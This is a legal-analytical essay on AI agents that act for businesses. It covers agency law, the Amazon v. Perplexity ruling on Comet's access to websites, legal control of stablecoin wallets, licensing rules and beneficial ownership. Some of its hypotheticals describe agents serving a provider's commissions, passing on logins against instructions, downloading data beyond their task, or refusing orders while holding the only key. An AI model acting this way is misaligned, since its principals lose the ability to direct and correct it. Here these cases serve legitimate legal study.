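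The right to direct another's acts is a much less helpful test when a provider and a deployer both direct the same agent. Suppose the provider, P, builds in instructions that stop the agent, O, from buying weapons, whatever the deployer, Ines, wants. That gives P some control, but it doesn't mean that O buys office supplies on P's behalf. Similarly, a car-hire company that limits a car's speed doesn't become responsible for where the driver goes.

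The answer is less clear if P tells O to favour suppliers that pay P a commission. O would be serving P's interests while spending Harbour's money. Cheong and colleagues describe a study of 23 language models in which most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. If O were a person, Harbour could complain that its agent was secretly working for someone else. With software, both companies have some right to direct O, but the test doesn't determine how to divide responsibility between them.

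Delegating to a stranger's agent causes a different problem. Suppose Harbour had hired Quay to arrange a delivery, and X passed the job and the $800 to Y, an agent belonging to a firm that neither company knew. Y would be Harbour's legal subagent only if Harbour had consented to Quay's appointing others and Y's firm had agreed to act for Harbour under Harbour's control. AI agents can arrange such a handoff in seconds without anyone at the three firms considering either question. Without that consent and agreement, Harbour would have no right to tell Y what to do with the money, though it might still have a claim against Quay if the delivery never arrived.

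## Whose access it is when an agent logs in to a website

Ines can give O her login for a supplier's website, but the supplier owns the computers behind the site and may not want agents there. In the United States, such a dispute can fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law. A court then has to decide whether the user accessed the site with the help of software or the company behind the software accessed it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled on this question in Amazon v. Perplexity on 4 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit as the first federal appeals court to consider how the law applies to AI agents.

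The CFAA carries criminal penalties and lets victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

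Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet that runs on the user's own computer. It has an optional AI agent, the Assistant. If a user asks the Assistant to find a phone charger on Amazon, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the user's request.
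3. Perplexity's servers work out the next step, such as opening a product page, and send back an instruction.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which sends any new request to Amazon.

The user's computer handles all communication with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers determine where to go next. Perplexity also told reporters that users' credentials stay on their own devices (Sriram and Nair, 2025, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*).

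Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products weren't authorized to use the store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity then declined to use a user-agent string (a label a browser sends to identify itself) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, and sued in November 2025.

### The March injunction

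On 9 March 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal district judge in California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which is a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found that the Assistant probably entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and that the customers' permission wasn't enough.

This reasoning came from the Ninth Circuit's 2016 decision in Facebook v. Power Ventures. Power, a rival social network, used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power needed permission from both the users, who controlled their data and pages, and Facebook, which stored the data on its own servers. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the injunction as extending this principle to AI agents.

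The judge also had evidence of losses. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that Amazon had spent well over $5,000 on its response, including employees' time building tools to block Comet. But the Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold during Perplexity's appeal, so it never took effect.

### Why the Ninth Circuit disagreed

Perplexity argued on appeal that none of its computers had entered Amazon's. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address at checkout without anyone thinking Apple has visited the shop. Amazon replied that the Assistant's actions should count as Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers were sending it instructions for navigating the store. According to Stockopedia, Eric Tung, one of the judges, suggested at the hearing that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which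 Perplexity was using to go in.

The court sided with Perplexity and lifted the injunction. It took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and only the user's browser had communicated with Amazon's servers. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves count as entry. The court also ruled out the Assistant, which it called "a tool, not a person", because the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. It therefore treated the user as the one accessing Amazon.

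The judges distinguished Power Ventures on two grounds. The earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had mostly analyzed whether it had permission. Power's own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook. Under the new ruling, a court considers permission only after it has established that the defendant accessed the computer.

The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's theory, shoppers themselves might be guilty of helping Perplexity break in. Amazon's claim under California's similar computer-access law failed for the same reason as its federal claim.

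This is a sensible reading of "access", but we can't infer much about control from it. Someone giving directions over the phone can choose every turn without being in the car. Perplexity's servers similarly guided the Assistant through Amazon's store, and the court didn't need to decide how much power that gave Perplexity.

The judges were assessing Amazon's chances of success on an early record, before trial, and said they were not creating a legal regime for AI agents. They left open claims such as those in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. They also did not decide whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that gave Perplexity itself access to Amazon's servers.

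Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, discusses that last question in comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. He expects courts to look more closely at what providers do for their users, and thinks a provider that crosses some "undefined and currently invisible line" will become the one legally responsible. He also asks how the ruling affects Perplexity's users, whom Amazon might now try to sue instead.

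### Amazon's case and its opponents

Amazon's complaints go beyond hacking. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) objected that Comet hid what it was doing and might not choose the best price or delivery method. It also warned the district court about risks to customers' data and extra work for its advertising systems, which must identify automated traffic before billing advertisers. The Ninth Circuit found the evidence of harm to shoppers weak and the security concerns unconvincing. Perplexity said Amazon sued because it wanted to keep showing people adverts.

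Several civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued that users operate the Assistant, so Perplexity doesn't access Amazon. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined its brief. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed another brief, which urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the anti-hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. EFF's technical argument is strong for Comet, but it would be harder to make about an agent that runs on a provider's own servers.

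On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). This appears to be the latest ruling in the case.

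The lawsuit has since continued in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. It accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with the activity of Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon could prove that those servers contacted the store directly, the August ruling would lose its main factual basis. That may be difficult, because Amazon's own expert had earlier conceded that Perplexity made no direct requests, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*.

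Amazon has also started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, says both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said Muse can use a password from secure storage without seeing it. Amazon compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

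### Agents on the provider's own servers

Comet may turn out to be unusual. When one of OpenAI's dots opens a shop's website, for example, the request comes from a cloud computer that OpenAI supplies, not from the user's laptop.

If access depends on where the software runs, OpenAI could be the one accessing the shop, even if the user gave the same instruction that a Comet user would. No appeals court has decided this, but Cooley warns that agents carry a greater legal risk when they don't go through the user's computer. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents visit. A provider could follow this advice by sending every request through the user's laptop while its own servers still made all the decisions. This might change the legal answer, but the provider would have as much control as before.

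Perplexity's earlier shopping tool, "Buy with Pro", is a better example of access by a provider. Amazon alleged that the tool placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, according to Retail Insight Network. If so, Perplexity had its own accounts with Amazon, and it would be much harder to say that only the shopper accessed the store.

The test in Power Ventures is whose permission counts, so the result is the same wherever an agent runs. Once a shop has told the agent's provider to keep out, the user's consent isn't enough. This rule is simple to apply, but it lets any website make an agent's access a possible federal crime just by objecting. Amazon might not like that result, because its "Buy for Me" feature makes purchases on other retailers' sites.

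In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary in the digest of Harvard's law and technology journal, Wu (2026) argues that courts should instead ask whose task the agent is carrying out. Courts would presume that an agent carrying out a user's task has the user's right to enter the website, and that the agent's provider shares that right. The website could overcome the presumption by showing that the provider had used the login for its own purposes. A dot buying a charger for its owner would therefore be in the same position as Comet.

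This approach borrows from agency law's rules on actual authority. Wu also finds support in Oracle v. Rimini, a 2018 Ninth Circuit case. Rimini used automated tools to download support files for Oracle's customers, although Oracle's terms banned that method. The court found no violation of California's computer-access law because the downloading itself was generally permitted.

Wu's other main precedent is less convincing. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), a police sergeant took money to search a database, against his department's policy. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't broken the CFAA because he was entitled to use the database. Wu argues that a shop's ban on certain software likewise limits how a customer enters, not whether she may. But this assumes that the agent is just the customer's software. If the provider is a separate visitor, as Amazon contends, the customer's right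 to enter doesn't settle whether the provider may enter too.

A website also usually lacks the evidence needed to apply the errand test, because it never sees what the user asked the agent to do. Wu replies that the site can examine the requests it receives and obtain the rest through discovery, the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit. The site might therefore have to sue before it could find out whether it had a good case.

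An agent can also serve its user and its provider at the same time. Suppose it buys the charger its user wanted, but chooses a seller that pays the provider a commission. The presumption would probably hold, because the user's task still required the login. Wu would leave the commission to areas such as consumer and competition law. If the provider used the same login to collect prices for its own shopping service, the presumption would fail.

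### When O passes a login to S1

Suppose Harbour has an account with a packaging wholesaler, and S1 runs on a second provider's servers. Ines gives O the login to place an order, and O passes it to S1. Each test then attributes the access to a different party.

The location test points to the second provider, since its machines contact the wholesaler. That provider may never have heard of Ines, and O, which runs on P's servers, decided to pass on the login. If S1 worked through a browser on Ines's laptop instead, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would point to her. The test depends only on the last computer before the website, whatever the delegation chain behind it.

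Under the permission test, the wholesaler's refusal would bar S1 even if Ines had approved the handoff. But the wholesaler might not know S1 was using the site, because S1 would be using Ines's login. Power Ventures concerned a company that had received an express refusal, so it is a poor guide to cases where a website doesn't know an agent is there. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is therefore more persuasive than its hacking claim, since a website can't give or withhold permission for a visitor it can't recognise.

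The errand test works better for the handoff. While S1 is ordering Harbour's packaging, it is on Harbour's errand, and the number of agents or providers in between doesn't matter much. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, whom Wu quotes, adds that someone acting for an account holder has narrower rights than the account holder. S1 could place the order, but it would have no right to close the account, even if the password made that possible.

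Wu's proposal concerns one agent and its provider, so it doesn't settle the case in which Ines had told O not to share the login. S1 would still be doing Harbour's work, but O would have had no actual authority to give it the job. A court would have to decide whether it mattered more that S1 was working for Harbour or that O had disobeyed Ines.

The test also works poorly when an agent strays from its task. Suppose S1 finishes the order and then, for no clear reason, downloads every invoice in Harbour's account. The download isn't part of Harbour's errand, but it doesn't serve either provider's business. Wu would treat the entry as authorized to the same extent as if Ines had made it herself. Ines is entitled to see those invoices, so the wholesaler would probably have no hacking claim against anyone, even though nobody asked S1 to download them.

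## Legal control of digital assets

The public ledger behind a stablecoin carries out any payment that has a valid signature, whereas a website's owner can refuse a login. Commercial lawyers therefore needed a way to determine who possesses a token, much as a person can possess a coin. In the United States, section 12-105 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model commercial law that each state enacts for itself, provides one. Cahill's *Code Meets Code* (2026), a law firm's briefing, counts 34 jurisdictions that had enacted the amendments containing this section by April 2026. New York's version took effect on 3 June.

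The section applies to "controllable electronic records", which Cahill thinks plausibly include Bitcoin and payment stablecoins. Suppose that it covers Harbour's tokens and that New York law governs them. Control under this section is separate from ownership, so a thief can have control while the owner does not.

### What a controller must be able to do

Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* (2026), a person has control if the record, or the system that stores it, gives that person all of the following:

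1. The power to enjoy substantially all the benefit of the record. For a stablecoin, this mostly means being able to spend it or cash it in.
2. The exclusive power to stop others from enjoying that benefit.
3. The exclusive power to transfer control to someone else. This includes systems such as Bitcoin's, in which a payment uses up one record and creates another.
4. A way to readily identify itself as the holder of these powers, such as a name, an account number, an office or a cryptographic key.

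Harbour meets all four requirements for the $100,000. Ines's master key can spend the whole balance. She can cancel the other keys or move the tokens to a new wallet, and she can sign a message with the master key to prove that she has these powers. She holds the key as Harbour's director, so Harbour has control.

As in agency law, a "person" in the UCC can be a company but not a piece of software. O therefore couldn't have control under this section even if Ines gave it the only key.

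Once Harbour shows that it can exclude others and transfer the tokens, a court also presumes that these powers are exclusive, and anyone who disputes Harbour's control has to prove otherwise.

### Shared keys

"Exclusive" has an unusual meaning here, because a person can share an exclusive power with someone else. But a person's power isn't exclusive if they can act only when another person acts too, and that other person either can act alone or transferred the interest in the asset to them.

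Suppose a bank lends Harbour money and takes a security interest in the wallet, which is a right to be repaid from the tokens if Harbour defaults. Harbour is the transferor of that interest. Who has control then depends on who can sign:

| Signatures needed for a payment | Does Harbour have control? | Does the bank have control? |
|---|---|---|
| Either Harbour's or the bank's | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Yes | No |
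| Harbour's, with or without the bank's | Yes | No |
| The bank's, with or without Harbour's | No | Yes |

When Harbour and the bank must both sign, the bank lacks control because it needs the signature of Harbour, which gave it the security interest. Harbour keeps control even though it needs the bank's signature, because the bank can't act alone and didn't transfer the tokens to Harbour. Cahill's summary suggests that anyone who needs another person's signature lacks control, which is stricter than the section itself.

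These rules don't work well when the second signature comes from an AI agent. Suppose O could pay alone, while Ines needed O's signature. If O were a person, Harbour would have lost control. But O isn't "another person", so the exception doesn't apply. A court might treat O's key as Harbour's own, reasoning that O is Harbour's tool. If P could make O sign, the court might instead treat the key as P's, and Harbour would lose control to P. In the actual case Ines doesn't need O's signature, so the problem doesn't arise.

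The section also doesn't require the sharing to be voluntary. A human thief who copied the master key could have control alongside Harbour, but S2 couldn't, even though it can reach the same key through the backup.

This matters because the UCC protects some people who receive tokens. According to Cahill, a purchaser who obtains control of a token such as Bitcoin for value, in good faith and without notice of any property claim can take it free of those claims. If the thief spent Harbour's tokens at an innocent shop, the shop could keep them. A supplier that shipped goods after S1 exceeded its authority might also be able to keep the tokens, even if agency law wouldn't have made Harbour pay.

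### Automatic transfers and control through someone else

A person's power can remain exclusive even if the system limits how the record may be used or is programmed to transfer it. Cahill gives the example of a lending program that automatically liquidates a borrower's tokens. The UCC's official commentary treats such a transfer as inherent in the record, so the borrower has control until the transfer happens.

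O's daily limit is this sort of restriction if the wallet's own program enforces it. O itself doesn't qualify, because it isn't part of the wallet's protocol and nobody programmed in advance which payments it would make. But Harbour doesn't need this provision to cover O, because O isn't a person whose power could compete with Harbour's.

A person can also have control through someone else, such as a custodian. The custodian must have control itself and acknowledge that it has control on the customer's behalf. The acknowledgement alone doesn't create a duty to the customer, who will usually want a contract as well. The person who transferred the interest can't fill this role, so Harbour's bank would need a custodian other than Harbour.

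An AI agent can't be the custodian either. X could send Quay a message acknowledging that it holds the $800 for the firm, but X has no legal control to hold for anyone. If a court treated the message as Quay's act because X is Quay's electronic agent, Quay would have made the acknowledgement to itself.

### Factual control in English law

English law traditionally divided personal property into things in possession, such as coins, and things in action, which are rights that the owner can enforce only through the courts, such as debts. Crypto-tokens don't fit easily into either category. The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* provides that a thing can still be property even if it belongs to neither. The Act took effect on 2 December 2025, and its only substantive section doesn't mention control. The Law Commission for England and Wales (2025) explains that the Act follows the direction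 of recent court decisions and removes the remaining uncertainty.

Under the Commission's own criteria for this third category, as listed in Simmons & Simmons' *Crypto View*, a thing must exist independently of people and of the legal system. It must also be rivalrous, which means that one person's use of it prevents another's.

The concept of possession fits intangible assets poorly, so the Commission proposed factual control instead. The law firm A&O Shearman describes this as the ability to exclude people from a thing or permit them access, and to use the thing in the ways it can be used. Factual control depends on what someone can do in practice, regardless of who holds legal title.

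On 19 March 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel, published its *Report on Control of Digital Assets*, which gives judges and lawyers non-binding guidance on how such control works. The report covers direct, multi-party, smart contract-based, delegated and layered control, according to *UKJT Report on Control of Digital Assets published* (2026) by the barristers' chambers 3VB.

Ines has direct control of Harbour's wallet because her key alone can move the tokens. Circle's wallets need two key shares, so control of them is closer to shared. A spending limit that the wallet's program enforces is a simple case of program-based control. Control is delegated when an exchange or custodian looks after a customer's keys, and layered if, for example, the custodian has another firm store them.

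O is harder to classify. It resembles a custodian because it has a key and uses it for Harbour, but a custodian is a person or company. It also resembles a smart contract, a program that moves assets on a blockchain, but Mayer Brown's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026) describes smart contracts as following predefined rules, whereas O decides what to buy as it goes along.

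The summaries of the Taskforce's report published by 3VB, Mayer Brown and DLA Piper don't mention AI agents. The Taskforce deals with liability for harm caused by AI in a separate legal statement, as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026) explains. The report's general advice could still help with agents. According to DLA Piper's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026), courts should look at how people actually exercise control in the particular system.

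DLA Piper also describes how the report distinguishes a private key from a bank password. The holder of a private key has genuine control of the asset, since the key can move it whatever a court has decided. Knowing the password to a bank account doesn't give someone genuine control of the money, because deleting an entry in the bank's ledger doesn't cancel the bank's debt to its customer.

Stablecoins fall between the two. Whoever holds the private key can move the token, but the token is worth a dollar mainly because the issuer will redeem it. Issuers such as Circle can also freeze tokens at a particular address. A thief with Harbour's master key could therefore move the $100,000, but the issuer could still refuse to redeem it.

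### Who needs a licence to move customers' money

Control has a different purpose in financial regulation. In the United States, a business that accepts money from one person and sends it to another usually has to register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, and obtain state licences. A company that spends only its own money doesn't, so Harbour doesn't have to register or obtain these licences for O's purchases. A provider whose agents can move customers' funds may have to do both.

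FinCEN's 2019 guidance on digital currencies set out the federal test for companies that provide wallets. The test depends on who owns the value, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment system, and whether the intermediary has "total independent control" over the value. A company has such control if it stores its customers' tokens and keys, even if its contract lets it move the tokens only on the customers' instructions, but not if it only supplies one of two necessary keys.

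P probably doesn't have total independent control of Harbour's wallet. Even if P could use O's key, it could spend only $5,000 a day, and Ines can cancel the key or pay from the wallet herself. Circle's agent wallets also seem to fall outside the test, because Circle can't move the funds without the user. But if a provider kept the only keys to its customers' wallets so that its agents could pay the customers' bills, it would probably have to register, even if no employee ever looked at a payment.

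The word "total" excludes partial control of many wallets, even when the combined amount is large. If P ran agents for 10,000 customers on the same terms as Harbour, it might be able to move $50 million in a day without total control of any wallet. A regulator worried about theft or money laundering would have good reason to look at the combined amount.

The test is also on uncertain legal ground. Stanford Law School's *Agency*, a page in its tracker of financial rules, classes the guidance as informal rather than as a regulation. The *Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act of 2026*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would put a similar idea into statute by exempting "non-controlling" developers and providers from the rules on money transmission. CryptoSlate's *Why writing open-source code is suddenly an existential risk* (2026) explains that "non-controlling" means having neither the legal right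 nor the unilateral ability to move other people's funds.

The reference to a legal right could matter for a firm like Quay. If X held customers' money and Quay had a contractual right to move it, Quay wouldn't qualify for the exemption, even if it had no key. The position of AI providers is less clear. A developer who publishes an agent for people to run on their own computers probably couldn't move the users' funds. A provider that runs the agents itself might be able to change their instructions and send the money elsewhere, which looks much like a unilateral ability.

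The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports the exemption because it separates people who provide financial services from people who write software. The DeFi Education Fund, a campaign group, argues that the exemption would bring the criminal law on unlicensed money transmission into line with FinCEN's guidance. The National Sheriffs' Association objects in its *NSA Letter to Senate on CLARITY Act* (2026) that criminals will use the exempted platforms.

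The exemption is now part of a larger cryptocurrency bill, the Clarity Act. On 15 September 2026, the bill got 49 votes in the Senate, short of the 60 it needed to advance (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). It still hadn't passed by mid-November (Daodu, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026).

### Why nobody may control the $800

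X can spend the $800 in its wallet, transfer it and stop everyone else from using it. If X were a human employee, it could have control under section 12-105 and acknowledge having that control on Quay's behalf. But X can't be the controller because it is software. Quay could be, since it is a company, but it may not have X's powers.

It doesn't matter much that nobody at Quay has seen the key. Many people keep cryptocurrency on a small device that stores the key and signs a payment when they press a button, and they never see the key either. If X signs whatever Quay tells it to, it works like one of these devices, and a court that regards software as its user's tool could find that Quay has control.

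If X doesn't obey, Quay's claim depends on whether it can get the key some other way. Cahill cites an official comment that someone who has a private key but lacks the hardware needed to use it still has the necessary powers. Quay might be in the opposite position, with the hardware but not the key. If X runs on Quay's own computers and an engineer could copy the key from the computers' memory, Quay can reasonably argue that it already has the power to spend the money. That argument fails if the key is in a chip that nobody can open. Quay would also struggle to identify itself as the holder of the powers, since it couldn't sign a message without X's help.

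So if X won't follow orders and nobody can extract the key, no person has control of the $800 under section 12-105. An English court would probably reach the same result. X has both practical abilities that make up factual control, but Mayer Brown describes control as a relationship between a person and a thing. English law has long treated goods in an employee's care as in the employer's possession, and a court might extend that idea to X. The extension would be more convincing if X normally did as Quay told it.

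If X had authority to accept payment for Quay's goods, the $800 probably belongs to Quay, even though Quay can't access it.

### What a creditor or a court can do

Suppose a lender has a security interest in everything Quay owns. It can protect its claim by filing a public notice, which works even if nobody controls the tokens. Normally, another lender that obtained control would take priority, even if it came later. No rival is likely to get control of the tokens in X's wallet, so the first lender's priority is fairly safe, although it can't collect the $800.

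Harbour's bank might benefit from Quay's lack of control. If Ines had paid the $800 in tokens into a wallet that Quay controlled, Quay could normally have taken them free of the bank's security interest. If Quay never obtained control, the bank could argue that its security interest still covers the tokens, unless it had agreed to let Harbour pay suppliers free of that interest.

Quay could also have trouble if someone copied X's key and took the money. In Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li, a 2026 case that DLA Piper describes, an English court struck out a claim for conversion of digital assets. The court held that conversion, the wrong of interfering with another person's goods, applies only to tangible things. Quay would have to rely on other claims, such as unjust enrichment or breach of confidence. DLA Piper expects these cases to involve questions about whether the claimant had control, how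 the claimant lost it and who has it now. Quay might be unable to prove that it ever had control.

Applications for freezing and disclosure orders also often depend on who controls a wallet and its keys. A court can order Quay to return the $800 to Harbour, but it can't give a legally binding order to X. If X obeys Quay, this makes little difference. If it doesn't, Quay may be unable to comply, and courts don't usually punish people for failing to do something impossible. Quay would have to convince the judge that compliance was impossible, and the judge might not be very sympathetic to a firm that had let its agent generate the only key.

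Harbour may not need those particular tokens. If it paid for goods that never arrived, it can sue Quay for $800 and collect from Quay's other assets, as long as Quay has enough of them.

The court could also order the stablecoin's issuer to act. The GENIUS Act, a US law passed in 2025, requires issuers to be technically able to freeze, seize or destroy tokens when they receive a lawful order. The issuer could therefore freeze the $800 without X's key, and might be able to destroy the tokens and issue replacements to whoever the court chooses. This option would not exist if X held bitcoin, which has no issuer.

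## Beneficial ownership and the search for a human controller

Property law can leave a wallet like X's with no controller. But under anti-money-laundering law, a bank that takes on a company as a customer has to look for the company's beneficial owners, the human beings who ultimately own or control it, however many other companies stand in between. Neither a company nor software can be a beneficial owner.

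### Three steps to a human being

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards. They give a bank three steps to follow:

1. **Ownership.** The bank looks for people with a controlling stake in the company. FATF gives 25% as an example of a threshold.
2. **Control by other means.** If nobody has such a stake, or the bank doubts that the owners are really in charge, it looks for someone who controls the company in another way, such as through a contract or the power to appoint directors.
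3. **Senior manager.** If the bank still can't find anyone, it identifies the person who runs the company.

The last step produces a name for any company with a human manager, but the manager may be following someone else's orders. If an AI agent did all the managing, this step might not produce a name either.

The European Union's version is in *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which takes effect on 10 July 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*. Article 52, *Beneficial ownership through ownership interest*, sets the threshold at 25% or more of the shares, votes or other ownership interest, including rights to a share of the profits.

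The regulation also changes the order of the search. Under Article 51, *Identification of beneficial owners for legal entities*, a bank must look for control by other means in parallel with ownership, so it can't stop at a shareholder with 30% if somebody else controls the entity. Article 53, *Beneficial ownership through control*, defines control as the possibility of exercising significant influence and imposing relevant decisions. If the search finds nobody, the bank records the senior managers but doesn't treat them as beneficial owners. That seems more honest than the usual fallback of treating them as owners, because the record shows that no controller was found.

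The United States has moved the other way. The Corporate Transparency Act was meant to give the government a database of companies' beneficial owners. On 11 August 2026, FinCEN permanently exempted US companies and US persons from reporting, and said it would delete the information US persons had already provided. Only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the US still have to report, and only about their foreign owners (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*). Randall (2026), in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn*, reports that 99.9% of companies are now exempt.

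American banks must still identify everyone who owns at least 25% of a company customer, plus one person with significant responsibility for managing it. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed to confirm that banks needn't repeat this check each time the same customer opens another account, and to specify what they must collect about each owner. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) summarises the proposal. If Harbour is a US company, its bank may know who owns it while the government has no record.

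### Ana, Ben and the arithmetic of control

Suppose Ines owns 40% of Harbour and a holding company owns the other 60%. Ana owns 40% of the holding company and Ben owns 60%. The usual way to work out an indirect stake is to multiply along the chain:

Ana: 40% × 60% = 24%

Ben: 60% × 60% = 36%

If someone holds stakes through several chains, the EU rule normally adds together the stakes calculated for each chain, according to Better Regulation's *Article 52 Beneficial ownership through ownership interest*.

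Multiplying the stakes along the chain gives each person's share of Harbour's profits. If Harbour and the holding company both paid out all their earnings, Ben would get $36 of every $100 Harbour earned. But multiplication is a poor way to work out who decides, because Ben can outvote Ana at the holding company, which can outvote Ines at Harbour. He therefore gets his way at Harbour, although his multiplied stake is smaller than Ines's.

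One alternative is to follow majority control from link to link, without multiplying the percentages. The US Treasury uses a similar method for sanctions, freezing the assets of any company in which people under sanctions together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. An indirect stake counts only if it runs through companies that are themselves at least half owned by such people.

| Person | Multiplied stake | At least 25%? | Majority at every link? | Would sanctions on this person alone freeze Harbour's assets? |
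|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 40% | Yes | No | No |
| Ana | 24% | No | No | No |
| Ben | 36% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sanctions rule can miss large combined stakes. If Ines and Ana were both under sanctions, their combined stake in Harbour would be 64% by multiplication. But Ana owns less than half of the holding company, so her share wouldn't count. Ines's 40% isn't enough by itself, so Harbour could keep using its money.

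An owner can easily avoid the 25% threshold by adding companies. If Ben put one more company into his chain and kept 60% of it, his multiplied stake would fall to 21.6%, but he would still win every vote. Under Article 54 of the EU regulation, *Coexistence of ownership interest and control in the ownership structure*, anyone who controls a company with a direct stake in the customer is a beneficial owner if the chain mixes ownership and control. This covers Ben however small his multiplied stake becomes. Ana may also count as a beneficial owner, despite her 24%, because another provision of the article could apply to people in her position.

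Ines is still important despite these calculations, because she has the master key and can empty the wallet immediately. Ben can have her replaced as director, but he has no key. If she refused to hand hers over, he would need a court order or some way to get it without her cooperation.

### Is there a percentage in a chain of agents?

A chain of agents has no real equivalent of Ana's 24%. Shares in a company add up to 100%, so one person's share can grow only if somebody else's shrinks. But if Ines gave O a copy of the master key, each of them could spend the whole balance, and a third copy for S1 wouldn't reduce what the other two could do.

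A spending limit restricts how much an agent can spend at a time, but doesn't give it a right to that part of the money. So O's limit of $5,000 a day isn't a 5% stake in the $100,000, and S1's $1,000 isn't a 1% stake. At $5,000 a day, O could spend the whole $100,000 in 20 days.

If any three of five keys can approve a payment from a wallet, each key is like a vote, and whoever can give orders to three of the agents holding them controls the money. Obedience can also be measured as a percentage. If O follows Ines's instructions 90% of the time and S1 independently follows O's 90% of the time, her instructions get through both links 81% of the time. That figure measures how reliable her control is, so a regulator couldn't sensibly compare it with a 25% ownership threshold.

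The link-by-link method applies to agents better than the multiplication does. Article 53 defines indirect control as control of the companies in between, with direct control identified at every level. For agents, we could similarly ask whether each party can impose decisions on the next one. Ines can instruct O and cancel its key, and O can instruct S1, so the chain holds as long as O and S1 obey. The chain from Quay to X has only one link, which breaks if X ignores Quay.

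A majority stake in a company is good evidence of control because company law obliges the directors to respect the result of a shareholder vote, and a court can enforce it. An instruction to an AI agent has no such legal backing, so the right to instruct one is good evidence of control only if somebody has checked that the agent complies.

### Software that moves money for strangers

Regulators already have to find the people behind software in decentralised finance, or DeFi. DeFi services let people trade, lend and borrow through programs on a blockchain instead of through a bank. Many have no obvious owner, and people who hold "governance tokens" vote on changes to the program, sometimes under false names.

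FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance* (July 2026) is the closest thing to an official test for AI agents that handle money. The standards apply to any person with "control or sufficient influence" over the arrangement, but the report doesn't treat the software itself as a regulated business. The arrangement includes the program and the people and organisations around it. Control means being able to take key decisions, such as changing or pausing the program, spending its reserves, or deciding who may use it. A person who derives significant economic benefit from the service can also count.

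FATF lists seven on-chain indicators, which investigators can look for in the programs and the public ledger, and five off-chain ones. Not all of them suit AI agents, but investigators can apply most of them to O and X.

| Indicator | Points to, for O | Points to, for X |
|---|---|---|
| **On-chain** | | |
| Power to upgrade or stop the program, or a back door into it | P, which runs O; Ines can at least stop its payments | Quay, if it can update or stop X |
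| Power to set limits, fees and other settings | Ines | Quay, if X follows its settings |
| Choice of the outside data the program uses, such as prices | Whoever chooses O's sources | Whoever chooses X's sources |
| Control of essential keys and programs | Ines | No person, unless someone can extract X's key |
| Receipt of fees or profits | Harbour, and P if it earns commission | Quay, if X passes on its earnings |
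| Power to admit or exclude users | Ines, who can cancel other keys | Quay, if it decides whom X deals with |
| Concentrated voting power | Nobody, since there are no votes | Nobody |
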